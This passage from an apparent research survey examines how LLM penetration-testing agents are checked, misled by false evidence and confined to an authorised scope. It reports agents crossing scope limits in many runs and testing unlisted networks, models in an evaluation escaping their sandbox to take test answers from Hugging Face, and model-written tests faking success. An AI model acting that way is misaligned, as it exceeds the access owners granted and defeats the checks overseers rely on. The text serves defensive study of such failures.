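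A record of what the agent has tried can limit the damage. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the full PTFusion, which has a graph and a history of actions, with versions that had only one or the other. The full system succeeded in all five runs on each of six practice targets. The version with only the graph failed every run on one target, where it kept repeating commands that did not work because it had no record of having tried them. The researchers had tailored the instructions to each target, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere, but the comparison suggests that a graph is a poor substitute for a record of failures.

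### The cost of independent facts

Taking the facts from scanners prevents the agent from introducing errors into them, but the resulting model may be too incomplete to use as a check. Stevanovic and Wachter tested their pipeline on 54 web-security tasks. It took a median of 24.9 seconds and always produced at least one path to the goal. But on average, its paths included only 53.7% of the types of weakness the tasks required, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those types.

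Under the closed-world assumption, a checker that used these graphs would reject many sound steps. An agent that took the graphs as advice would have to find the relevant paths among many more irrelevant ones. Stevanovic and Wachter did not test either use, and they say the model is not yet complete or precise enough to guide an agent reliably. One of their three scanners also analyses source code, so it would be no use in a black-box test.

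## When the target supplies false evidence

A checker can let the agent take a step, observe what happens, and accept only the claims that the evidence supports. This is called dynamic verification, and it is the main alternative to predicting whether the step can work from a symbolic model such as an attack graph. In the three-machine example, the agent would try the direct login from W to D, the login would fail, and the checker would reject any claim to control D. The checker would not need a record of which machines can reach which, so gaps like those in Stevanovic and Wachter's graphs would do no harm.

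The system under attack produces most of the evidence. If its responses are false, the observer records false information, and any graph built from that information contains the same error.

### Testing claims by observation

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to look for flaws in operating systems, device firmware and web applications. They found dynamic verification effective at filtering out false positives, though they give no measured rate. In one firmware project, the agent found blank encryption keys in the code and reported a weakness in the device's Bluetooth encryption. When a human operator asked it to validate the finding, the captured traffic was unencrypted, and the device's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys. The agent then withdrew the finding, which was based on a correct reading of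 the code and was disproved only by the device's behaviour.

Agents can also filter false alarms by reasoning about code without running an attack. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gave three agent frameworks the alarms that code scanners raised on a benchmark of small Java programs. The scanners had flagged over 92% of the harmless programs, and the best combination of agent and model reduced this to 6.3%. But aggressive filtering also threw out some real vulnerabilities.

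*OpenAnt* (2026) used both methods in sequence. Language models first reasoned about whether an attacker could exploit each of 376 suspected flaws, and 190 passed. Automated tests then confirmed 144 of those, or 76%. The tests failed to reproduce 13 of the other 46 and were inconclusive for 24, while the remaining 9 ended in errors or a blocked test. Some of the 46 may still be real, because flaws that depend on precise timing are hard to reproduce automatically.

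Agents judge their own attacks badly, so *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) has a separate checker decide what a test showed. The checker holds secrets that the researchers planted in the target. The agent submits its evidence, and the checker reports whether it matches. On a set of small test programs, only 42% of the successes that the full system's agents claimed were real, and only 19% of those that a simpler agent claimed. With the checker, the figure is 100% by construction, because the system counts only the successes that the checker has confirmed.

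This design requires control of the target, which an owner has but an ordinary black-box tester does not. It also does little to help an agent find flaws. The system produced confirmed attacks on ten of 25 real web applications when it had a public description of the flaw, and on four when it did not.

### Real effects that prove too little

An attack can produce a real effect that does not prove the agent's claim. In Bajaj and colleagues' work on about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration they ran against a local copy of the site. A second automated screening removed about half, but the researchers still found many false positives among the rest.

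They give two main reasons. Some of the flaws were exploitable only in the test environment, which lacked conditions present in the live system. Others depended on a misunderstanding of what the application was supposed to do. In one case, the agent reported that one user could access another user's data, when both were entitled to it. A checker can observe that a user received some data, but it needs a statement of policy, such as the one administrators supply to MulVAL, to determine whether the owner meant to allow it.

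A test written by a language model may also be faulty. *PoC-Gym* (2026), which generates attacks on Java programs, found that many of them looked valid when they ran. The researchers had to trace which code had executed to avoid overestimating success. Common errors included hard-coding a result and simulating a vulnerability. *SmartPoC* (2025) did better with programs that run on a blockchain, where experts agreed with over 98% of its confirmations. It still warns that a model can make a test pass by changing the behaviour of the program it is supposed to attack.

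Oke and colleagues' checker avoids these problems because it looks for the attack's effect in a running target that the agent cannot alter directly. But it does not establish the cause, so a different flaw with the same effect would pass. To confirm a particular flaw, the researchers therefore also tested whether the attack used the right part of the application.

### How false responses get into the model

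All these faults can occur when the target behaves normally. A target that returns false responses causes a further problem, because the agent may report exactly what it saw and still be wrong. Three variations on the three-machine example show how this would affect a precondition check:

| False evidence | What the record says | What is true | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| F accepts the login but returns a refusal | The agent does not control F | It does | Blocks the sound step of reading the credential for D |
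| F contains a fake credential for D | The agent holds a credential for D | It does not | Passes a login that cannot work |
| The agent logs in to a copy of D | The agent controls D | It controls only the copy | Confirms that the agent has reached its goal |

Remedies for facts the agent invents do not help when the target supplies false evidence. ChainGraph saves the raw output, but that output contains the false response. A rule that accepts a credential only after a recorded read would also accept a fake credential, because the agent did read it.

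### Decoys and copies

Defenders already build systems that return false evidence on purpose. One example is a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a worthwhile target. *AgentTrap* (2026) presents a honeypot for penetration-testing agents. The honeypot adapts its false responses to the agent's behaviour so that they remain convincing over several steps.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, built a defence similar to the case in the third row of the table. Their software monitors visitors to a web application. Once it identifies an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own fake secret. The researchers tested this defence against ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. In 110 valid runs, ARTEX never compromised the real application, but its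 attacks worked on the copy in 61. A checker that looked only for a working attack would have confirmed these successes, though the real application was unharmed.

ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 110 runs, including 20 in which it had no working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no fake secrets in 80 runs. The two attackers had different models, software and instructions, and the researchers recorded each one's answers differently, so the comparison does not show why Opus submitted none.

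When ARTEX did become suspicious, it was because of consistency checks. In one run, it noticed that a page reported success even for requests that should have failed, and concluded that the page could not be trusted. But in five runs, ARTEX's report called one item a decoy and presented another planted value as genuine. A structured record could make consistency checks more systematic, but they would still not detect a decoy whose responses were consistent.

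In an authorised test, the owner could give the checker a list of decoys and copies. The agent would not need to see the list, so the test could remain black-box for the agent. Roh and colleagues did not test this, because in their experiments the agent was an intruder that the owner wanted to mislead.

### A controlled test of false responses

Experiments with honeypots mostly measure whether the defence stops an attack. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how false responses affect an agent's ability to establish that a flaw exists. The researchers placed a program between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The website processed every request normally, but in half the runs the program changed certain responses before the agent saw them. The flaw was still there, and the agent could still reach true evidence by at least one route.

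The experiment had 450 runs in 225 matched pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same model, task, tools and budget, but only one had altered responses. Five models each ran 15 pairs on each of three tasks.

The main measure is grounded verification, which requires three things:

- *E*: the agent obtained the required evidence of the flaw.
- *C*: its final report presented the flaw as confirmed.
- *S*: the record of the run supported that claim.

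A run counts only if all three hold:

*G = E ∧ C ∧ S*

Software determined whether the agent had obtained the evidence. Language models judged the report and the support for it without being told which model had written it or whether the responses had been altered. A human security expert audited all 450 judgements. The measure excludes correct claims that the agent could not support and evidence that it found but left out of its report.

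| Task | Effect of the altered responses | Responses altered | Grounded, normal responses | Grounded, altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a flaw in database access | Hid the proof that an attack had worked | Every matching one | 33 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Find sensitive data in a login token | Removed that data from the token | The first | 63 of 75 | 44 of 75 |
| Show that one user can open another's shopping basket | Misstated whose basket it was | The first two | 34 of 75 | 30 of 75 |

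All five models fell to zero successes on the database task, although each had succeeded in at least 4 of its 15 normal runs. On the token task, GPT-5.5 accounted for much of the drop, falling from 11 successes to 3, while GLM-5.2 went from 9 to 10. The difference of four on the basket task is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the type of evidence. A login token can be inspected again or replaced, whereas the proof of the database flaw came from a single interaction. But the tasks also differed in how long the alteration lasted. On the token and basket tasks, an agent that retried could eventually receive a true response to the same kind of request, but on the database task every matching request returned a false one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the alteration's duration from that of the type of evidence.

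### More work without recovery

On the database task, the median run with altered responses had 14 more actions after the first affected response than the matching normal run, and 9 more repeated actions. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, the agent tried a substantially different approach, but it did not recover the proof in any of those 19. Someone watching only the amount of activity might have mistaken the extra actions for thoroughness.

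More time did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues ran another 18 pairs with only Kimi-K2.6 and twice the time limit. The agent reported a database flaw as confirmed in 16 of the normal runs. It did not clearly do so in any of the altered runs, though four reports were ambiguous. The researchers did not test whether allowing more tool calls would have helped.

In the token task, the agents obtained the required evidence in 45 of the 75 altered runs and used it to produce a supported report in 44 of those. Most failures therefore came from not recovering the evidence rather than from reporting it badly.

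The agents already had instructions to treat the target's responses as untrusted, and not to accept or reject a finding based on them alone. This warning was not enough on the database task. We can't tell whether it helped on the other two tasks because there was no comparison group without it.

The main error in this experiment is a missed finding, not a hallucinated step, but hiding evidence can also lead to an unsupported claim. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent failed to recover the proof of the database flaw and then presented an unrelated result as confirmation. The website did have such a flaw, but nothing the agent had seen established it. A checker that compared the claim with an accurate model of the website would have passed it as true, while one that compared it with the agent's evidence would have rejected it. An owner deciding whether to trust the agent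 needs the second verdict, though one who wants to know what is wrong with the system might prefer the first.

### Forging a confirmation

False evidence from a target can mislead software with fixed rules as well as language models. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) studied a system that uses language models to judge possible flaws and fixed rules to confirm them. The system labels a finding that passes a rule "confirmed by observation" and reports it as fact. They tested whether someone who controlled the tested application's responses could make a rule confirm a flaw that was not there, and succeeded for 9 of the 15 rules.

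An attacker could forge evidence for a rule if the rule based its decision on data the attacker controlled and the attacker could know what would satisfy it. The number of fixed values a rule looked for made no difference. One rule with 14 such values resisted forgery, while another with a single threshold did not.

A pattern found in 15 cases may not hold elsewhere, so Fujiyama and Shamim tested it on 16 rules from other modules, recording their predictions before attacking any. They forged all 12 rules they had predicted to be forgeable and failed to forge the other four. But they had given the attacker slightly more power after one prediction failed. Under the original assumptions, 13 of the 16 predictions were correct.

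One of the 12 forged rules was a graph-reachability check from a scanner for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. It could be forged under both sets of assumptions. Even an error-free graph search can return a path that does not exist if the target supplied a false link.

The weakness extends beyond one product. Fujiyama and Shamim also examined 12,203 confirmation rules in a public collection for a widely used scanner, and 95.8% of them relied only on data that the scanned machine wrote. They could score 10,925 of the rules automatically, and they forged data that satisfied 10,325 of those. They tested the rules' written specifications, without any live targets.

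In the original system, false evidence fooled the fixed rules more easily than the language models. A typical rule was fooled when the attacker controlled 2% of the response. Three of the eight language models were hardly ever fooled, and the other five were fooled when the attacker controlled a median of 50%. The models had at most 16 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Accepting a finding if either the rule or a panel of models confirmed it did not help. This combination was fooled in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel alone.

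### Deterministic checks and trustworthy checks

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input, but the verdict is trustworthy only if the input is reliable too. MulVAL's engine, a classical planner and a database query are all deterministic. If one of them works from a false response, it will reach the same false conclusion every time, so repeating the check cannot expose the mistake.

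The guarantee behind precondition checks has the same limit. To decide how much a verdict is worth, an owner has to trace each important fact to its source:

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent | The agent invents or misreads something, or repeats a false response |
| Raw tool output | Mostly the target | The target returns a false response |
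| The owner's inventory | The owner | It is incomplete or out of date |
| A secret planted at random | The owner | It may show that an attack worked without showing how |
| A log kept on another machine | That machine | Someone controls that machine too |

These sources have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between several facts from the same source. If F's responses and a log kept elsewhere both show that the agent logged in to F, one false response cannot account for both. It could, however, account for ten entries in an attack graph if they all came from F.

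### Moving the decisive evidence

The six rules that resisted forgery depended on something outside the attacker's control, such as a secret that the tester had generated or a separate reading of what the server had stored. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore designed a stricter policy, which confirms a finding only if one of these rules supports it or at least two of the forgeable rules agree. In their tests, the policy reduced the share of successful forgeries from 97% to 0%.

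The policy also confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings that the original rules had confirmed when there was no attack, because each of these had triggered just one rule. This figure is hard to interpret, since the labels came from the same forgeable rules and nobody had independently verified that all 39 findings were real. If most were, the stricter policy would produce many false rejections.

A third verdict, which sends a finding with limited support to a person instead of rejecting it, solves most of this problem. All 39 findings were then either confirmed or sent for review, and successful forgeries stayed at 0%. The software sent 97% of the forged evidence for review but none of the clean evidence without a flaw, though the clean sample had only 27 cases. The extra work came from attacks and from real findings with only one source of support. The third verdict resembles the "unknown"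 that a precondition checker needs for reasonable guesses, but a person has to resolve it.

These rates come from one system, and 84% of the evidence came from one application. Shamim works for OmiCore, the company that develops the system, which is a reason to want an independent test of the remedy. However, the company had little to gain from reporting that most of its own rules were forgeable.

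The protection also depends on what the attacker controls. The 0% applies to an attacker who can change responses but does not control the scanned machine. An attacker who controls the machine receives what the tester sends, including information that was supposed to be out of reach. Under that assumption, none of the rules in the public collection remained out of the attacker's reach.

This situation can arise even in an authorised test with a cooperative owner. An intruder could already control F, and finding that out may be one purpose of the test. Evidence from F alone could not then establish whether the agent's login to F had worked or what F contained. A log on separate network equipment could confirm that W had connected to F, but not whether the credential the agent found there was real. The agent or the owner would have to try the credential on D to find out.

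## Using a model to limit what an agent attempts

A step can be sound, and the evidence for it genuine, even though the owner never authorised it. In the three-machine example, this is true of the login from W to F if the owner has not agreed to a test of F. To limit an agent, software needs a statement of what the owner permits, which attack graphs and catalogues do not normally contain.

### Targets, techniques and effects

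A target limit specifies which systems the agent may act on. A technique limit specifies which kinds of action it may use, and an effect limit specifies what damage or disclosure it must not cause. Let *T* be the set of permitted targets, *K* the set of permitted kinds of action and *X* the set of forbidden effects. An action *a* is within all the limits when

*target(a) ∈ T*, *kind(a) ∈ K* and *effects(a) ∩ X = ∅*

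Suppose the owner permits scans and logins on W and F, and forbids anything that interrupts a service. An agent can then break any one of the limits while keeping to the other two:

| What the agent does | Target permitted? | Technique permitted? | Effect permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans D without interrupting anything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses passwords on F without interrupting anything | Yes | No | Yes |
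| Scans F, and an old program there crashes | Yes | Yes | No |

With a reliable record, software can check the target and technique before an action runs. Effects are harder to check because they depend on what happens afterwards. A planner can rule out only the effects listed in the action's description, and an accidental crash is unlikely to be among them.

An agent acting on one system may also affect another. If F copies every password change to D, changing a password on F also changes it on D. Reading D's credential on F involves only F, but it reveals a secret that gives access to D. An owner who has authorised tests of F alone needs to decide in advance whether either action is acceptable.

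*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) gives an example on a single website. The agent has an ordinary account on a company's helpdesk and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The system's owner permits attempts to read the ticket but forbids reassigning it. If the agent reassigns the ticket to itself and then reads it, it has broken the rules, but a list of permitted machines would not catch this because the agent stayed on the permitted system.

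### What professional practice requires

Human testers are supposed to agree on these limits with the owner before testing begins. In its guide to security testing, NIST describes a planning phase, before any testing, in which testers identify the rules, set the goals and obtain documented approval from management. NIST warns that a test can damage or disable systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it.

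Al-Sinani and Mitchell's *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems* describes the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a practitioners' guide, as widely adopted. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "scope" for what the testers will test and "rules of engagement" for how they will test it. The PTES contents list has separate entries for address ranges, third parties, denial-of-service tests (attempts to make a service unavailable) and start and end dates. A list of addresses would therefore cover only part of what the testers and their client have to agree on.

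Planning cannot settle everything, because testers often find systems that nobody listed. In NIST's scheme, they return to discovery after an attack gives them new access. They should be careful with what they find. According to the guide's advice on wireless networks, an unknown device inside an organisation's building may belong to a visitor or a neighbouring organisation, so testers should generally identify and locate it rather than actively scan it.

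For an agent, this makes the closed-world assumption a sensible default for permissions. If a system is missing from the list, the agent should leave it alone until the owner adds it. The same assumption is much riskier for facts about the network, where an unrecorded connection may exist but not have been found. Software that stores both in one graph should treat a missing permission differently from a missing network fact.

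### Limits on choice and limits on execution

A limit on choice restricts what the agent may select, or tells it to restrict itself. An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action when the agent tries to run it, regardless of what the agent selected. A command can satisfy the first limit and still violate the second, because it may do more than the selected task. Suppose a task list permits only "scan", and the model selects "scan" but writes a command that scans F and then changes one of its settings. Software that checks only the selection would let the command through.

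Lists of tools have the same weakness. When Peng and colleagues removed named tools from one agent system, the system did more of its work with general-purpose code, so a list of tools does not limit what an agent can do.

Instructions are the weakest limit on an agent's choices, because they work only as far as the model follows them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on false responses, a single set of instructions covered all three limits. It confined the agent to one website, ruled out brute-force scanners, and forbade destructive actions and bulk copying of data. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the agent worked on a university's network with a written list of address ranges and an order not to test any address outside them. Such instructions are still necessary, since an agent cannot stay within a boundary it hasn't been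 given.

*Beyond Automation* recommends enforcing a target limit with software that checks each tool call against the authorised targets and a proxy or gateway that restricts the agent's network access. A gateway that filters only the traffic leaving W would stop a connection from W to D. But once the agent controls F, it can act from there, and traffic from F to D may not pass through that gateway. The owner would need a second barrier between F and D.

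A gateway is also less useful for the other two limits. It can check whether a connection goes to F, but usually not whether the connection will crash a program there. The owner can prevent some effects more simply, for example by giving the agent an account that can read data but not change it. That would have prevented the reassignment in the helpdesk example, if the site applied the restriction correctly.

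Enforcement can work very well for rules that can be expressed in software, as it did in He and colleagues' tests of airline-booking and other agents. Rules such as "do not interrupt the service" are harder to turn into a test that a monitor can apply before the action runs.

### How often agents leave their scope

Caldwell and colleagues measured how well agents keep to a limit given only as an instruction. They built 30 web-security tasks, each with a secret that the agent could reach only by leaving its scope. Eight models attempted every task, both with no restrictions and with a stated scope. If an agent with a stated scope submitted the secret, it must have crossed the boundary. For the remaining runs, a language model read the complete record to look for violations.

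Agents left their scope in 558 of the 1,440 restricted runs, or 39%. The submitted secrets prove 227 of these violations, and the other 331 rest on the judge's verdicts. In an audit of 100 runs, a human expert found that the judge had missed no violations but had wrongly flagged 14 of the 50 runs it marked as violations, so the true rate is probably somewhat below 39%. It would presumably be lower still in ordinary tests, where an agent often has a permitted way to reach its goal.

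The share of runs that stayed within scope varied widely between models, from 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking. Trinity solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks, and this low ability may partly explain why it stayed within scope so often. But more capable models did not always go out of scope more. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more unrestricted tasks than Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within scope about twice as often, in 70% of its runs.

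Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope both as a casual message and as a formal brief with rules of engagement. Across all the models, violation rates for the two versions differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Owners should still state the scope clearly, but they can't rely on formal wording to enforce it.

Human supervision did not solve the problem either. In the controlled trial in *Beyond Automation*, 40 testers in 20 matched pairs spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a company network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other had no language model.

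| Testers | People who left scope | Out-of-scope attempts |
|---|---|---|
| With a language model | 15 of 20 | 505 |
| Without a language model | 2 of 20 | 8 |

Four people accounted for 87.1% of the 505 attempts, so the total is weak evidence about a typical tester. The number of people who left scope is better evidence, and it shows the same pattern. In a single run without a human, the agent made 73 out-of-scope attempts, even though it never got past the outermost part of the network. The trial counted only actions against unauthorised systems, so it doesn't show how often anyone broke limits on techniques or effects.

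The logs record some of the ways testing went outside the authorised scope. One agent found an unlisted part of the network while testing two authorised parts, and tested it without asking. Another refused to test networks outside its scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. In a third case, the agent proposed an unauthorised network as one of several options, and the tester selected it. The agent later recognised that the network was not in the original scope, but continued because the tester had approved it.

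The tester in that last case had no authority to extend the scope. Software could prevent unauthorized extensions by storing the owner's list of targets where neither the agent nor the tester can change it, so that selecting an option never adds a target.

### When an enforced limit fails

An enforced limit can fail too, especially when the agent is good at finding flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test environment. The models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the test answers from a database there.

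The models had no direct internet access from the environment. They could install software packages only through an intermediary program, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

This was an evaluation rather than a penetration test with an agreed scope, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It is poor evidence of how often a normal testing agent would escape, but it does show that the software enforcing a limit can become a target. Monitoring caught the activity after the barrier failed. OpenAI's security team noticed that something was unusual, and Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems.

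### Could a fixed tree bound an agent?

Nakano and colleagues suggest that their fixed tree of ATT&CK techniques could be used "to bound attacker actions" in audits of a single threat model and in safety-critical tests. The tree would have to meet very different requirements for each use.

In an audit of one threat model, the owner wants to know what an attacker with a certain set of techniques could achieve. The tree suits this well because its tasks can represent those techniques, and program code, not the language model, determines which tasks are available. If the agent uses a different technique under a permitted name, the main harm is to the audit's conclusion, because the report will name the wrong technique for the break-in.

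The suggestion is much weaker on protection against damage, which a safety-critical test needs. The tree leaves out ATT&CK's Impact tactic, which covers deliberate destruction and disruption, so the agent can't select a task whose purpose is to cause harm. But a permitted scan can crash a fragile program, and the tree doesn't list side effects or control which machine a command goes to. A human tester ran the commands in the trial and could have stopped a dangerous one, but a fully automated version would need software to do that.

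The trial measured completed subtasks and queries to the model, but not whether the agent stayed within a limit. It also used practice machines, where a crash would have done little harm.

Task completion is a poor measure of whether an agent obeys its restrictions. In *ScopeBench*, Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of its unrestricted runs and 9.4% of its restricted runs, but Caldwell and colleagues counted violations in 30% of the restricted runs. In some of the runs with violations, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the secret, and in others it found the secret but did not submit it.

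To test the fixed tree directly, researchers would record every command and have people compare it with the selected task and the owner's limits. They would also need to record each command's effect on the target, since a command can match its task and still cause damage.

### Rehearsing on a copy

When nobody can predict an action's effects from its description, an agent may be able to try it somewhere safer first. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) does this for flaws whose exploitation can crash the program being tested. The system tries the action on an isolated copy of the program and runs it on the real target only after it has worked on the copy.

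The method needs a faithful copy of the program. In a black-box test, the agent must first take the program from the target, which may break a limit on disclosure. The owner could avoid this by supplying a copy, but the test would then be less of a black-box one. Testing even a good copy of one program does not show what would happen to other systems that rely on it.

Andreucci and Castiglione tested their system in eight scenarios, including some with undocumented flaws, and report that it prevented crashes on the real targets. Eight scenarios are too few to establish that an action is safe, because even if eight independent attempts produced no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 31% at 95% confidence. Rehearsal is a reasonable precaution for an action the owner has already authorised, but it does not make an action acceptable on a system where any interruption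 would be dangerous.

### The dual-use problem

A structured model that makes an authorised agent more reliable can also make a criminal's agent more reliable. A criminal has no reason to keep the scope list and could delete it, leaving the parts that help with planning. Al-Sinani and Mitchell warn that tools built for defence may make attacks easier if developers release them without suitable safeguards.

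The fixed tree gives some support to this worry because it helped the weakest model, Llama-3-8B, the most. Llama-3-8B completed about five times as many subtasks with the tree as without it, while GPT-4 completed only three more. Nakano and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own equipment, where no outside provider could monitor its use or refuse requests, and they have published their code.

However, a human ran the commands in that trial, and none of the models completed the two hard machines even with the tree. The results show that structure can help a weak model with practice exercises, but not that it would let an unskilled person break into a defended company. Newer models may also gain as little from the tree as GPT-4 did.

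Checking for hallucinations could also help attackers. A reliable checker would have saved the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign some of the work of validating Claude's claims.

The usual reply is that defenders benefit too. OpenAI argues that security teams need capable models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and cites the role of Hugging Face's own AI agents in stopping the July intrusion. OpenAI sells such models, and its models caused that intrusion, but the incident is still a real example of defenders using AI during an attack.

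The trial in *Beyond Automation* measured how much a language model helps testers. Those with a model produced 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without. But they worked from the outside, as an attacker would, and 13 of the 20 with a model reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without, so the same help could serve attackers or defenders. The network's owner benefits only by repairing the weaknesses, which was not part of the trial. The trial also tested access to a language model rather than the addition of an attack graph.

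The contests run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Teams did better when they gave the graph-based digest to their defender than to their attacker. This supports the reply, but the result comes from one company's agent, and a better digest might help attackers more.

A system's owner can supply an accurate inventory, plant secrets and keep logs on separate machines. An outside attacker normally has none of these, so checks that developers build on them should help defenders more than attackers. General knowledge about attacks doesn't give defenders this advantage. ATT&CK is public, so withholding a tree built from it would delay a competent attacker only until they built their own.

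## What a fixed model leaves out in an open environment

Suppose W can reach D after all, over a maintenance connection that nobody recorded. The agent has logged in to F, read the credential for D, and now proposes to log in to D directly from W. The login would work, because the agent controls W, holds the credential and has a connection. The checker's model contains the first two facts but not *reaches(W, D)*, so the checker rejects a valid step.

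The agent can still take D through F, so the test may look complete. The owner then reads that the route to D runs through F, closes the connection between F and D, and leaves D open to anyone who controls W.

### Treating the unrecorded as false

The checker blocked the login because of the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the assumption a formal definition. For any simple fact *p* and database *DB*:

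*if DB does not prove p, assume that p is false*

In Reiter's example, a reader who finds no entry in an airline's database for a certain flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that that flight doesn't connect the two cities. The assumption saves a lot of work, because false statements usually far outnumber true ones. A network of 1,000 machines has 999,000 possible one-way connections, and few owners would want to record each one that is absent.

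The closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Reiter thought most applications met this condition. An airline does, since it decides which flights exist. A black-box tester starts with almost no knowledge of the network and learns about it piece by piece.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown. A checker that followed it would correctly return "unknown" for the login from W, but it would also return "unknown" for every other unrecorded connection, including those that don't exist.

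The closed-world assumption also handles partial knowledge badly. Suppose an administrator remembers that either W or F has a connection to D, but not which. The database then contains "*reaches(W, D)* or *reaches(F, D)*" but proves neither fact separately, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose rules each have at most one positive conclusion, like the rules in the three-machine example. But such a database cannot store the administrator's "or" statement, and it can be consistent and still be wrong about W.

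### Four kinds of gap

The unrecorded connection is one of four ways in which a model can fall short of the network it describes:

| Gap | Example | Usual mistake by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| A fact nobody has discovered | W can reach D over an unrecorded connection | Blocks a login that would work |
| A fact that has changed | A new firewall rule cuts F off from D | Passes a login that fails |
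| A detail lost in abstraction | Two machines share the name D | Passes a step aimed at the wrong one |
| A technique nobody has catalogued | D's login program has an unknown type of flaw | Blocks an attack that would work |

When facts change, the agent needs new observations. PentestGPT v2, the agent that Deng and colleagues built, timestamps every entry in its store of facts, so software could find the old ones. Someone must still decide how old is too old for each kind of fact, because a password can change at any moment, while a server's operating system may stay the same for years.

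Lost detail is harder to repair because every useful model leaves things out. Suppose D is actually two machines that share an address and take turns answering. The agent logs in to one, the software records *controls(D)*, and the next action reaches the other machine and fails. Splitting D into D1 and D2 in the model would fix this error. But a more detailed model has more facts to discover and keep current, so adding detail tends to widen the first two gaps.

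Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent confined to their fixed tree cannot use any technique outside ATT&CK. A complete map of the network would not help with this, because it would describe the network's contents rather than the techniques available to an attacker.

### Conditions nobody thought to list

A checker usually blocks a good step when its model lacks a fact, but it passes a bad step when the model lacks a precondition. Adding the missing precondition fixes only that case. McCarthy's *Circumscription* calls this the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list becomes, someone can always think of another requirement.

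The login action in the three-machine example lists three preconditions, but a real login also requires that the account is not locked, that D accepts logins at that hour, that D has not reached its limit on simultaneous users, and so on. The plan is guaranteed to work only if the action descriptions are correct, and nobody can fully meet that condition.

McCarthy's remedy is a rule that the boat works unless something prevents it. The program then assumes there are no obstacles except those that follow from its facts. This keeps the rule short, and adding a newly discovered obstacle is enough to withdraw the conclusion that the boat works. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never overturns a conclusion that followed from the old ones.

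The same paper describes a case much like the unrecorded connection. In a well-known puzzle, six people must cross a river in a boat with two seats. Someone proposes that they walk half a mile upstream and use a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. Convention allows a person solving the puzzle to conclude that there is no bridge, but McCarthy writes that "in life it is a rule of conjecture", so at a real river he would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis.

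Practice targets are less open than real systems. Deng and colleagues note that designers make capture-the-flag challenges solvable, with a single attack path, while a real system may have no exploitable flaw or may require searching a large area. A fixed model that covers the intended path will do well on such a challenge even if it would miss most of the routes through a real company's network.

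McCarthy also considered giving the bridge a low probability, but objected that someone has to think of the bridge before assigning it one. This objection is weaker for *reaches(W, D)*, because software can list every pair of known machines and assign a probability to each possible connection. It still applies fully to an attack technique that nobody has imagined.

### What connects a symbol to a machine

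Even a complete list of facts and preconditions would be only a list of symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. He defines a symbol system as one that combines tokens by rules based only on their shapes. He compares such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols.

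A precondition checker fits this description. If an engineer replaced *reaches* with a nonsense word throughout the model, the checker would return the same verdicts. The symbols mean something to the administrator who reads them, and Harnad would call that meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad's question was about minds, but a checker's verdicts can be useful even if the software doesn't understand what D means, as long as D stands for the right machine. Harnad separates discrimination, which is telling whether two inputs differ, from identification, which is giving an input its correct name, and the checker depends on identification. Suppose the network reassigns D's address to a printer, and the model identifies D only by that address. The recorded facts still have the right form, so the checker passes a login that now goes to the printer, which the owner may never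 have authorised anyone to test.

A rule can respond to the wording of a statement and miss its meaning. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) worked with a newer version of PentestGPT in which ordinary program code checks each task before an agent may start it. The code rejected valid tasks whose descriptions ruled out an action, such as "do not read the flag", because it treated any mention of the action as a request to perform it. It lost the word "not" when it sorted sentences into types of task, although no fact about the target was missing. The researchers found and fixed the fault.

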